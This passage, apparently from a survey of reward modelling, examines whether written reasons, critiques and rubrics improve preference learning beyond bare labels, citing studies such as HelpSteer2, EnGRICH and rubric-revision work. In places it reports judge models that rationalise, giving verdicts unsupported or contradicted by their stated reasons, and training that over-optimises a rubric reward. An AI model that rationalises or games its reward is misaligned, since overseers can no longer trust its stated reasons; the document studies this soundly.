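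Exposure can widen the gap only if it leaves a trace in the text that the full model detects and the criteria miss. Two such traces remain in the story task. The first is notes added after posting, such as thanks to readers, which appear in 3.0% of high-scoring stories and 1.8% of low-scoring ones. On their own, these notes would give an AUC of about 0.506, so they explain very little. The second, the author's style, is more worrying. The dataset doesn't record who wrote each story, so the same author can appear in both the training and the test data. If a well-known author has followers who vote for everything they post, the full model can learn to recognize that author's style, and its predictions can then be mistaken for judgments of quality.

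Averaging is a third possible explanation for the difference between crowds and experts. One editor's choice reflects personal taste and mood as well as the story. Thousands of votes average out these influences, so a model can learn subtler regularities, which would exist in the editor's choice too but be harder to detect. Crowd tasks also tend to have more data. The paper reports in one place that the corrected gap does not depend on the amount of training data, and in another that gaps grow with data. If the second is right, part of the difference between crowds and experts may come from sample size.

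The correlation with the number of judges is therefore consistent with collective tacit knowledge, but does not favour it over the other explanations. To test between them, researchers could show the same stories to new readers in random order, without names or vote counts, and see whether the full model still predicts their choices better than the criteria do.

### Picking the best of several texts

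A gap of 0.1 in AUC is abstract, so Spangher and colleagues also compared the predictors' top choices. They took groups of texts in which people had chosen some and passed over others, such as the answers to one question, and found the text each predictor ranked highest. *Selection regret* is how much more often people had chosen the full model's top-ranked text than the other predictor's.

| Task | Regret | When the two disagree, full model right : criteria right |
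|---|---|---|
| Citations of a paper | +0.171 | 4.4 : 1 |
| Conference acceptance | +0.109 | 2.1 : 1 |
| Accepted mathematics answers | +0.067 | 1.4 : 1 |
| Papers picked for a talk or spotlight | +0.065 | 1.3 : 1 |
| Story upvotes | +0.061 | 1.5 : 1 |

The last row means that, in 100 groups of stories, only the full model picks a popular story in about 18, and only the criteria do in about 12. In the other 70, both succeed or both fail. Regret was positive in 13 of 16 tasks, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 100. When the researchers deleted criteria, regret rose along with the gap, whichever ones they removed.

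A small gap doesn't guarantee good choices. Accepted mathematics answers have a smaller gap than votes on mathematics answers, but their regret is higher (0.068 compared with 0.014). Regret depends on how close the candidates are, and a reward model used in training often has to rank several answers of similar quality.

Like the gap, regret has the weakness of taking people's recorded choices as the truth. If the full model has learned to recognize fashionable topics, it will pick the much-cited paper more often, and this will count as better judgement when measured by regret.

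### Stories written by language models

Training with reinforcement learning would show whether criteria lead a language model away from what people like. Spangher and colleagues left that to later work and ran a simpler test. For each prompt, three language models wrote 18 candidate stories under six sets of instructions, such as "write like a human". The researchers added the human stories for that prompt, and both predictors ranked all the stories.

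For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria's top-ranked story was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue. It got top marks for rising tension and payoff and zero for voice. The full model's top-ranked story was a first-person account with no dialogue ("I was never one for grand gestures"), which got zero for rising tension and payoff and top marks for voice. Each predictor ranked the other's favourite around tenth of 22. Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria likewise gave higher scores to escalation and dialogue, while the full model gave higher scores to rhythm, subtext and ambiguity.

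On average, the full model's top choice ranked at about the 70th percentile by the criteria, while the criteria's top choice ranked at about the 60th percentile by the full model. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. They reason that the full model accounts for what the criteria reward, but not the other way around.

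That reasoning doesn't quite explain the numbers. If the two sets of scores were both bell-shaped and simply correlated, each predictor's top story would on average rank equally high with the other predictor, no matter how much information one used that the other lacked. The difference must come from something else about the scores, such as many ties among stories that satisfy the same criteria. No person read the generated stories to judge which were better. The test shows that the two predictors give their highest scores to different stories, which is a reason to run the training experiment but doesn't predict its result.

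### What else the gap could be

Spangher and colleagues, who decline to call the gap tacit knowledge, rule out some other explanations and leave the rest open.

Six other ways of combining the criteria scores did no better, which is good evidence against the idea that the criteria were fine and the method combined them badly. For stories, a reconstruction of the full model's score from the criteria had a correlation of only 0.56 with the actual score. Adding the unreconstructed part to the criteria raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.773, close to the full model's 0.792. There was also no sign that the full model had simply memorized familiar texts, since the gap between it and the criteria was about the same for texts written after its original training data ended.

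A weak judge model is harder to rule out. Gemma did better than six other judges, and combining all seven raised the AUC by only 0.004 to 0.005 on the two tasks where the researchers tried it. Extrapolating to an ideal judge added at most 0.031. But all seven were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and more capable judges generally did better. Marking one criterion at a time may also waste some of a judge's ability. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) had language models compare whole Reddit stories without training them for the task, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with readers on 73% of pairs. AUC is also a share of pairs ranked correctly, but the two studies selected their stories differently, so comparing 73% with the AUC of 0.665 is only suggestive.

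No one who works in these fields wrote a rubric for the study. An experienced fiction editor might name a criterion missing from the thousands that were collected or written by machine. However, the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* did worse with expert-written rubrics than with direct comparison, so having experts write the rubrics doesn't guarantee better results.

For each task, two people read 50 texts that scored high under the full model and low under the criteria, and described what set them apart. In 62% of the texts they pointed to something on the page, most often clear writing or a twist. In 22% they pointed to something only a well-read person would notice, usually novelty. They could name these qualities but often found it hard to say more about them, and adding their descriptions to the criteria closed no more than 0.025 of the gap on any task. Much of this preference is articulable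 in hindsight but not to a judge model. Novelty, for example, is a good reason to prefer a story, but a judge model can't check for it without access to the other stories on the forum.

The data also can't distinguish a shared but unstated preference from differences between individuals, except in peer review, where the researchers know what each reviewer thought. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) note that people have different preferences in creative writing, and suggest that language models can benefit from adapting to each user. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* collects comparisons, ratings and written reasons from professionals to separate their agreement about good practice from legitimate differences in taste. Researchers could use such data to check whether the full model's advantage comes from what professionals agree on.

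A developer can learn more from the study about replacing labels with a rubric than about asking raters for reasons. It compares two ways of using the same labels, since the criteria also needed labels to find what mattered and how much each criterion should count. It has no data on which judgements people could have explained. An upvote on a story whose appeal every reader could describe, but no judge model could recognize, adds as much to the gap as an upvote nobody could explain.

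## Training with reasons and critiques compared with training on labels alone

The data behind the articulability gap contain labels but no reasons, so they can't show whether reasons are worth collecting. Several teams have tested this by training models on the same kind of preference pairs with and without written reasons. Labels alone did better in an early comparison, but adding reasons mostly helped in later ones, which used the reasons differently.

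### Learning to write a justification

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an Nvidia project, three to five annotators judged each pair of answers. Each annotator scored both answers for qualities such as correctness and coherence, marked one as slightly better, better or much better, and justified the choice in a free text box. Annotators could not choose a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

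The developer instructed annotators to judge answers first on whether they followed the prompt, then on correctness, formatting and clarity. If two answers were otherwise tied, annotators were to prefer the shorter one. These preferences were unusually easy for annotators to articulate because the developer had supplied many of the reasons in advance.

The researchers then filtered the pairs by agreement. For each pair, they kept the three most similar scores and averaged them. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three scores were far apart, and the 22% where the average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs, and agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Much of that rise is automatic, because the filter removes disagreement. The filter also can't distinguish a pair on which annotators guessed from one on which only some of them noticed a subtle merit.

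A typical justification was four sentences long, or about 100 words. According to a language model that classified them, 77.5% discussed helpfulness and 61.4% correctness, while 5.9% mentioned style, such as friendliness or humour, and 1.4% mentioned how well an answer matched the user's views or manner. This is better evidence of what annotators were willing to write down than of what they concentrated on, though the researchers take it as a sign that they concentrated on substance. In the same data, the second answer won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or annotators may have favoured whatever they read last. If annotators did favour the later answer, their written reasons left out the effect of position, as did those of the shoppers who chose the rightmost stockings and talked about quality.

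The researchers compared ways of using the data by training copies of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They tested each copy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the better answer is known.

| What the model learned to produce | Overall | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no extra training) | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
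| A full justification ending in a verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| The verdict alone | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| A score for each answer (Bradley-Terry) | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| The same, with strong preferences counting more | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

Models that learned to justify the verdict scored about two points lower than models that learned the verdict alone, and an ordinary reward model scored higher than both. The last row also used the strength of each preference, which annotators marked on a scale. The researchers multiplied the loss on a pair by 1, 2 or 3 according to how much better the winner was. This added 1.2 points, so the strength rating helped these models more than 100 words of explanation did.

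Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can infer on its own why one answer is better, and that what it infers is more effective than human-written explanations. They add that the dataset was small, general in subject and free-form, and that larger or more structured data could change the conclusion.

The result is also less one-sided by category than in total. The justifying model lost six points on reasoning (mathematics and code) but scored 2.2 points higher than the verdict-only model on hard chat. Hard chat requires telling a great general answer from a good one, and the researchers consider it closest to their training data. Excluding reasoning, the justifying model averages 89.2 and the verdict-only model 89.7. So the reasons may have helped a little on familiar material and transferred badly to code.

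### Rewarding a judge for the right reasons

Rewarding a judge model only for choosing the right one of two answers also reinforces many poor reasons, because the model will often choose correctly by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models' critiques with critiques that people had written of the same pairs. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the answer people preferred, its critique failed to match theirs 26% of the time, compared with 44% for one judge with 7 billion parameters. In mathematics, by contrast, models rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

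The human critiques came from HelpSteer3 (2025), a successor to Nvidia's dataset. Expert annotators explained their preferences between answers to general, programming, scientific and multilingual prompts, and commented on each answer separately. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, used the same dataset to train judges, rewarding them only when both the verdict and the reasons matched the annotators'.

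To compare reasons, the Qwen team first had GPT-5 split each written explanation into separate points. The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance and then gives a verdict. Another model scores how fully each of the judge's reasons makes each human point, from 0 to 1, and pairs them off so that no reason counts twice. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of the human points that the judge recovers:

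$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|R_k|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of preference pairs, $|R_k|$ is the number of human points about pair $k$, and $S_k$ is the total score of the best one-to-one matching.

In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators noted that answer A never named the product, used hashtags and ran over the limit, and that answer B left out the idea of playing "in advance". They preferred B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini. But o3 made three of the annotators' four points, for a consistency of 75%, and o3-mini made none. Instead, o3-mini praised B's emoji and the heading describing the ads as under 100 characters, without counting any characters.

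The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human points. The test allowed each model only five reasons, and those that matched no human point may still be good, because two careful critics can notice different faults. Having a human critique for comparison makes it much easier to judge another critique. On 49 hand-checked examples, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell a sound critique from a flawed one 73% of the time unaided, and 92% when it compared the critique's main arguments with those in a human critique. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, accuracy rose from 49% to 86%.

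For training, the Qwen team wanted the most important reasons to come first, so they used a measure from search engines called average precision:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{right verdict}] \times \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P_k \, \mathbb{1}[\text{reason } k \text{ matches}]$$

$P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match a human one, $|R_h|$ is the number of human reasons, and each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. Suppose the annotators gave four reasons and the judge lists five, of which the first, third and fourth match. If the judge's verdict is correct, the reward is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4, or about 0.60. The reward falls to about 0.36 if the same three matches come third, fourth and fifth, and to zero if the verdict is wrong.

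| Judge | RM-Bench, labels only | RM-Bench, labels and reasons | JudgeBench, labels only | JudgeBench, labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 83.6% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 84.9% | 87.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% |

RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and ignores style, and JudgeBench tests hard questions of knowledge and logic. The team then used the larger judges to train a language model. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard, a benchmark graded by language models, the model scored 62.0% when trained with the labels-only judge and 69.1% when trained with the other judge. On hard general prompts, it scored 19.1% and 21.2% respectively, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

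The team's explanation for the creative-writing gain is that creative prompts often contain a word limit or a required element, and a judge trained on reasons is more likely to check them. Counting words requires little tacit judgment of merit, so the gain may not show that stated reasons improve taste.

When the team rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to write good ones and then give a verdict that contradicted them, so the labels were still necessary. Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse, even though the verdicts were just as accurate. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, whereas it rose to 0.37 when the reward included reasons. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge seemed to pick a winner first and then find something nice to say about it, much as people did with the swapped photographs.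 On a separate set of creative-writing pairs, training on labels alone lowered consistency from 0.24 to 0.17, while rewarding reasons brought it to 0.25, so the reasons mainly prevented a decline.

The method also narrows what counts as a reason. GPT-5 was instructed to keep only specific problems that the text could support and to discard vague or subjective remarks. It would discard "It reads better", the goldfish rater's entire explanation. It also discarded some concrete remarks. When a user insisted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotized a minister called Geoffrey Hurd, an annotator pointed out that his first name was Douglas, and GPT-5 removed this as extraneous. So a rater must be able to articulate a reason, and a language model must then judge it specific enough. If no reason passes, the formula divides by zero, so a developer must either leave that pair out or score it by some other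 rule. The training data could easily end up filtered by explanation in this way without anyone having decided to filter it.

### Why imitation and reinforcement gave different results

The Nvidia and Qwen teams made slightly different comparisons. Nvidia compared a model that wrote reasons with one that wrote none, while Qwen compared two judges that both wrote reasons, only one of which was rewarded for getting them right. The Qwen result therefore shows that supervised reasons are better than unsupervised ones, but not that a judge that writes reasons is better than a reward model that only returns a score.

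The training methods also differed. The Nvidia model learned to reproduce the annotators' justifications word by word. This kind of training usually weights every word about equally, so the verdict is a tiny part of a 100-word example, and most of the training goes toward matching the annotators' phrasing. With reinforcement learning, the judge writes in its own words and is rewarded for making the right point. Splitting the explanations into points before training probably also helps, because it removes filler and repetition.

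Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *EnGRICH*, because they trained several kinds of judge from the same two starting models. They used 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 came with human critiques from HelpSteer3. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
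| Reinforcement, labels only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Reinforcement, matched reasons (the Qwen team's approach) | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Reinforcement, similarity to critiques (Wang, Wang and colleagues) | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitation came last among the trained judges on both models, and it made the smaller model worse than it was before training. Rewarding matched reasons on the same 12,000 pairs scored 4.5 and 1.4 points higher than imitation on the two models. That fits the idea that Nvidia's result came largely from imitation.

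The table gives less support to the Qwen team's own claim, since matched reasons do not beat labels here. Training with matched reasons used only a fifth as many pairs, though, so coming close might be impressive. A judge trained by reinforcement on the labels of the same 12,000 pairs would settle the question, but the table does not include one. The seven-point gain in creative writing did not reappear either. When Li and colleagues used Gemma judges to train a language model, it scored 18.9 on Arena Hard's creative-writing prompts with matched reasons and 19.2 with labels only.

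Wang, Wang and colleagues found a smaller benefit in their own experiments, which used 164,000 pairs. Removing only the reward for critiques lowered a 7-billion-parameter judge's average from 0.634 to 0.616. (The paper prints 0.648 for the full method, but its seven scores average 0.634.) They report that at this size, reward models that only return a score did better than judges that write critiques, although the two kinds of model were trained on different data.

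### Extending a few reasons to many labels

Reasons are expensive to collect, so a developer will usually have them for only some pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded reasons where they existed and verdicts alone elsewhere. The resulting judge was worse than one trained without the reasons, which they attribute to conflicting reward signals. Li and colleagues tried something similar with Gemma, and the scores averaged 67.4, the same as with labels only.

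EnGRICH instead uses the explained pairs to guess what a good critique of the other pairs would say. One auxiliary model studies the human critiques and learns to list, for any new pair, the points that a critique ought to cover. A second model marks each point as covered, missing or misstated. A judge that gives the right verdict earns 1 plus a bonus in proportion to

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

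where $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points covered, missing and misstated. With two points covered, one missing and one misstated, $q$ is 4/7, or about 0.57. If every attempt on a pair ends in the wrong verdict, the judge sees how one attempt did on each point and tries again, without being told which answer won.

This raised the averages by about three points over labels alone. But criteria inferred from explained pairs may not fit unexplained ones. If raters preferred an answer for its rhythm, the list of points may cover sourcing and structure but not rhythm, and the judge will receive its bonus for the wrong explanation. The damage is limited because the bonus also requires a correct verdict, and the unexplained label still determines which verdict is correct.

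Li and colleagues also varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 labels. Accuracy and the quality of the judge's critiques rose with more human critiques. This shows that reasons are worth adding, but it provides little evidence about the value of labels without reasons, since every version of the experiment kept the labels.

EnGRICH's results on fiction are mixed. On pairs of Reddit stories, the Gemma judge scored 69.6% with EnGRICH and 66.7% after reinforcement learning on labels alone, but direct preference optimization, which also uses only labels, reached 69.3%. On a second test of writing quality, EnGRICH led both labels-only methods by about 3.5 points. Reasons may therefore help with some literary judgements, but how much they appear to help depends partly on which labels-only method they are compared with.

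### Reasons written by a model after the fact

If human reasons are scarce, a language model can write as many as anyone wants. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, told a model which answer had won and asked it to explain why. They then added the explanation to direct preference optimization. Their starting point is that the probability of a preference together with its rationale $r$ splits into two factors:

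$$p(y_w \succ y_l,\, r \mid x) = p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)\; p(r \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. Taking the negative logarithm and adding a weight $\gamma$ gives the loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \gamma \log \pi(r \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

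The first term is the ordinary method, in which $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a Bradley-Terry probability. The second term gets smaller as the model assigns the rationale a higher probability. The model learns both to prefer the winner and to explain the preference, but when $\gamma = 0$, it learns only to prefer the winner.

On one of two datasets, training on labels alone took about 9,000 pairs before GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 60% of the time. When rationales were added, 3,000 pairs were enough. With more pairs, the rate rose above 66% with rationales but levelled off without them. Rationales reduce only the number of pairs needed, because the model has more text to process for each pair.

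Training with rationales also produced much shorter answers. On the same dataset, answers from the ordinary method were more than five times as long. Just and colleagues observe that answers get shorter when the rationales mention conciseness. They also found that the model learned faster from general rationales, which share themes such as clarity and directness, than from detailed ones about the particular answers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a few broad criteria that the rationales repeat thousands of times and that a developer could have written down in a short list.

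The rationales have to match their preference pairs. When the researchers shuffled the rationales among the pairs, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the originals. When they reversed the meaning of the rationales, the resulting model won 10%.

Just and colleagues also offer a theory of why rationales save data. It concerns the gap between a model's error on its training pairs and its error on new ones, and gives an upper limit for each kind of training:

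$$\text{gap with rationales} \le \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}\Big(I(\theta_r; Z) + \delta + \eta\Big)}$$

$$\text{gap without} \le \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}\Big(I(\theta_0; Z) + I(\theta_0; S \mid Z)\Big)}$$

In these formulas, $n$ is the number of pairs, $s$ reflects how widely the loss varies, $Z$ is the label, $S$ is the prompt with its two answers, and $\theta_r$ and $\theta_0$ are the models trained with and without rationales. $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Both models have to learn about the labels, so the first terms should be similar. The model trained without rationales may also absorb many accidental details of the texts, which the last term measures. With rationales, that term is replaced by $\delta$, which limits what the model still picks up from the texts, and $\eta$, which limits how much a rationale contains beyond the label. Both are supposed to be small. Each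 bracket is divided by $n$, so getting the same result from a third as many pairs would require a bracket one-third the size.

The guarantee weakens as $\eta$ grows, and $\eta$ is larger for more specific rationales. For example, a rationale that names one of 100 equally common faults carries about 6.6 bits of information ($\log_2 100$). A two-way label can account for at most 1 bit, so $\eta$ is at least 5.6. A weaker guarantee for specific rationales is consistent with general rationales teaching faster, but it also means that the guarantee is strongest for reasons that add almost nothing to the label. The theorem also describes a model that reads the rationale before predicting the label, whereas the loss trains a model to write the rationale after seeing the label. Finally, a lower upper limit on one gap doesn't prove that the gap itself is smaller.

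The experiment by Just and colleagues does not test what raters can articulate, because the model that wrote the rationales was given only the prompt, the answers and the verdict. Its rationales cannot contain anything else the rater had in mind. If a rater chose an answer because it was flattering, the model may well write that the answer was "warmer and more supportive", and training will then reinforce both the bias and the justification for it. In one of the two datasets, the original scores came from GPT-4 rather than a human rater. The experiment does show that adding a language model's general criteria for good answers can make labels easier to learn from. Human rationales might do that and also add information, but the experiment did not compare the two.

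### Critiques as instructions for revision

A critique that doesn't explain the rater's choice can still help a model revise an answer, and earlier work on language feedback mostly used critiques this way. Li and colleagues trace the idea to ILF, which trains a model on answers revised using feedback, and to Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which models revise their output after criticism or reflection. Some newer methods use revision in reinforcement learning, where a critique helps the model with problems it got wrong on every attempt. The Qwen team, who convert critiques into a numerical reward, say that raw text feedback is hard to use effectively in reinforcement learning.

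Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether judges trained on human critiques give better advice. A small model wrote several answers, the new judge chose the best two, and each judge criticised them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a new answer, with instructions to make only the changes needed to address the critiques.

| Answers | Mathematics | Programming | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.9% | 77.1% | 3.4% |
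| Revised, critiques from the labels-only judge | 67.0% | 82.3% | 6.6% |
| Revised, critiques from the judge trained on human critiques | 68.4% | 87.2% | 7.0% |

The same judge selected the answers in both revised rows, so the difference between them comes from the critiques. The difference is largest for programming, where a critique can point to a particular bug, and is under half a point on Arena Hard's open-ended prompts. Revising with either set of critiques improved the original answers, but some of that improvement may come from Gemini, which made the edits and is a much stronger model than the one that wrote the answers.

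Researchers also use strong models in place of expert critics. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to write 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. Claude reasons in writing about a story's merits before scoring it out of 100. Even so, its scores varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points when it graded the same story repeatedly. This setup is convenient for studying how to use feedback, but it covers only knowledge that a language model can already apply, so it leaves out the kind of merit that is hardest to articulate to a judge model.

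*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) tries to transfer experts' tacit knowledge of writing with only about 100 examples, each spelling out a chain of reasoning. The team reports that an earlier attempt to annotate creative quality as a tree of separate sub-items failed, and concludes that a holistic creative judgement does not divide well into independent parts. This conclusion conflicts with the Qwen team's approach of splitting every explanation into points, but matches the experience of the lawyers who judged documents better by direct comparison than with detailed rubrics.

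The paper measures success by changes in the probability that the model gives to texts in a separate benchmark, without human judges. Such a change can show that training altered the model's predictions about what good writing looks like, but not whether readers would prefer what the model then writes. If an expert can write out the reasoning behind a judgement, at least that part of the judgement was articulable all along, given enough time and the right questions.

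### The experiment that would test the filter

All these studies ask what reasons add to labels. None of them trains one model on the pairs that raters could explain, trains another on an equally large random sample, and compares the two. Nvidia's annotators justified every choice, and the filter that removed about a third of their pairs looked at agreement. Li and colleagues removed critiques and kept the pairs. (Whether having to justify a choice alters the label is a separate matter, which the annotation experiments address.)

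A comparison with a random sample of equal size would also be insufficient, because it ignores the labels that filtering discards. In the formal model's invented example, 500 random labels would be worth only 84 perfect ones, while the 500 explained labels would be worth 245, so filtering would look very effective. But with careful weighting, the full set of 1,000 labels was worth slightly more than the explained half. The experiment therefore needs at least two more models, one trained on all the pairs equally and one trained on all the pairs with less weight on the unexplained ones.

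Community Alignment has enough explained comparisons for all four models and would be a reasonable place to start, provided that the random sample matches the explained pairs in prompts and annotators. The test pairs matter just as much, because pairs about mathematics, code and factual questions, like much of RewardBench and JudgeBench, mostly test for merits that raters can state. A fair test would also include pairs that differ only in tone or style, each judged by several skilled readers who are not asked to explain their choices.

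## Training and judging by written criteria alone

A developer who wants only articulable preferences can go further than filtering labels and drop them altogether. The reward then comes from a rubric or a list of principles, and a judge model decides whether each answer meets each criterion. "Articulable" here means articulable to a judge model, whoever wrote the criteria. The simplest way to compute the reward is a weighted average:

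$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i V_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $V_i$ is 1 if the judge marks answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as meeting the criterion and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric for the goldfish poems has four criteria: the poem is about a goldfish (weight 3), it is optimistic (3), it is short (2), and it avoids worn-out images (1). If both poems meet the first three and only the looser poem meets the last, the looser poem scores 9/9 and the rhymed one 8/9. But a judge model that can't recognize a worn-out image may mark both poems as meeting the last criterion. Both then score 9/9, and reinforcement learning on that score doesn't favour either.

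### Why errors among the best answers matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show mathematically that a reward's mistakes about good answers do far more damage than its mistakes about bad ones. Imagine ranking every answer that the original model might write from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). An imperfect reward puts some of them in the wrong order. Training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the average true rank after training is

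$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $u$ is the rank that the reward gives an answer and $q(u)$ is its true rank. With $\beta = 0.1$, the answer that the reward ranks highest counts about 148 times as much as the one it ranks in the middle.

A perfect reward then gives an average of 0.90, meaning the trained model's answer beats a random answer from the original model 90% of the time. A reward that reverses the order within the worse half of the answers still gives 0.90, but one that reverses the order within the better half gives only 0.60. The trained model drifts equally far from the original in all three cases, so the drift penalty can't be used to distinguish them.

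The theorem assumes that equally good answers always get equal rewards, so it does not cover rewards biased toward length. It still points to a difficulty for rubrics, because good answers tend to share the merits that are easiest to write down, such as a correct date, and the differences that remain may be harder to put into words.

### Revising rubrics to separate strong answers

To find criteria for those differences, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt and then revise it after comparing two strong answers. They scored a pool of answers with the revised rubric, gave GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring ones, and repeated the process.

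One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and recurring pain at the inner corner of the eye. Two answers diagnosed a dangerous clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added credit for recommending an urgent scan and for noting that other nerves might be affected. The first answer then scored 25 out of 27 and the second 22. As printed in the paper, the second answer explains more fully how an infection could have caused the clot, but both get full marks on that point because the judge can only answer yes or no.

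Zhang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model. They had GPT-4.1 compare the trained model's answers with those of a stronger model of the same size, and they tested the trained model on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that scores answers against expert-written rubrics. For comparison, they trained ordinary reward models on labels from GPT-4.1.

| Source of the reward (health prompts) | Win rate | HealthBench |
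|---|---|---|
| Labels on pairs from the model itself | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Labels on those pairs and on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric revised with one pair from a weaker Gemini model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Rubric revised with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric revised with four pairs from 16 strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

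Rubrics written in advance did worse than bare labels, but rubrics revised using several strong and varied answers did better. In longer training runs, models trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics revised only once, peaked early and then got worse on both measures. With the most heavily revised rubrics, this over-optimization still occurred, but much later.

The comparison with labels is less fair than it looks in the table. Each label gave the reward model only GPT-4.1's preference between two answers, while GPT-4.1 wrote and repeatedly revised a whole rubric for every prompt. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which may favour a model trained on rubrics. GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the experiment contains no human preferences.

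GPT-4.1 could not fully articulate even its own preferences. When two answers were both fairly strong, the initial rubrics picked the one GPT-4.1 preferred 40.3% of the time, and the best revised rubrics 49.2% of the time. On weaker answers, the figures were 66.2% and 69.8%. Ties count as errors here, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, applied the rubrics, so not all of the shortfall comes from the wording. Still, the rubrics were less accurate on the stronger answers, where accuracy matters most according to the theorem.

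Zhang and colleagues chose one of their sets of general prompts by hand, excluding creative writing and any request with several equally good answers, such as a request for a bedtime story. Their results are therefore strongest for questions where experts could probably agree on what a good answer contains.

### Criteria extracted from unexplained labels

GPT-4.1 wrote those rubrics without any evidence of what people prefer. Developers can instead start with labels that raters never explained and search for criteria that reproduce them, as ARGO does with a reward model's choices. This gives developers a reward that people can read without requiring raters to articulate their preferences.

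Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, derive rubrics from one preference pair at a time. A language model is shown which answer won and writes a rubric to explain why. A judge applies the rubric to the pair. If the judge picks the losing answer, the language model revises the rubric, up to ten times.

This produces many overlapping criteria, so the next step selects a varied subset. An embedding model turns each criterion into a list of numbers, and the method looks for the set with the highest *coding rate*:

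$$C = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\,E^\top E\right)$$

The columns of $E$ are the lists of numbers, $|R|$ is the number of criteria, and $\varepsilon$ is set to 0.5. If each list is a vector of length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. After 70 pairs, new criteria no longer raised the rate, so the search stopped. A language model then grouped about 60 criteria under five headings: factual accuracy, following instructions, clarity, full coverage, and fidelity to the narrative and context.

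The table shows how accurately a judge model with 8 billion parameters picked the better answer under different kinds of guidance, along with the accuracy of two trained reward models of similar size.

| Evaluator | RewardBench 2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without guidance | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Judge with a prompt that people wrote in advance | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Judge with criteria from Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.7% | 84.5% |
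| Judge with Xie and colleagues' criteria | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Reward model trained on 26 million pairs | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| Strongest trained reward model | 86.5% | 90.9% |

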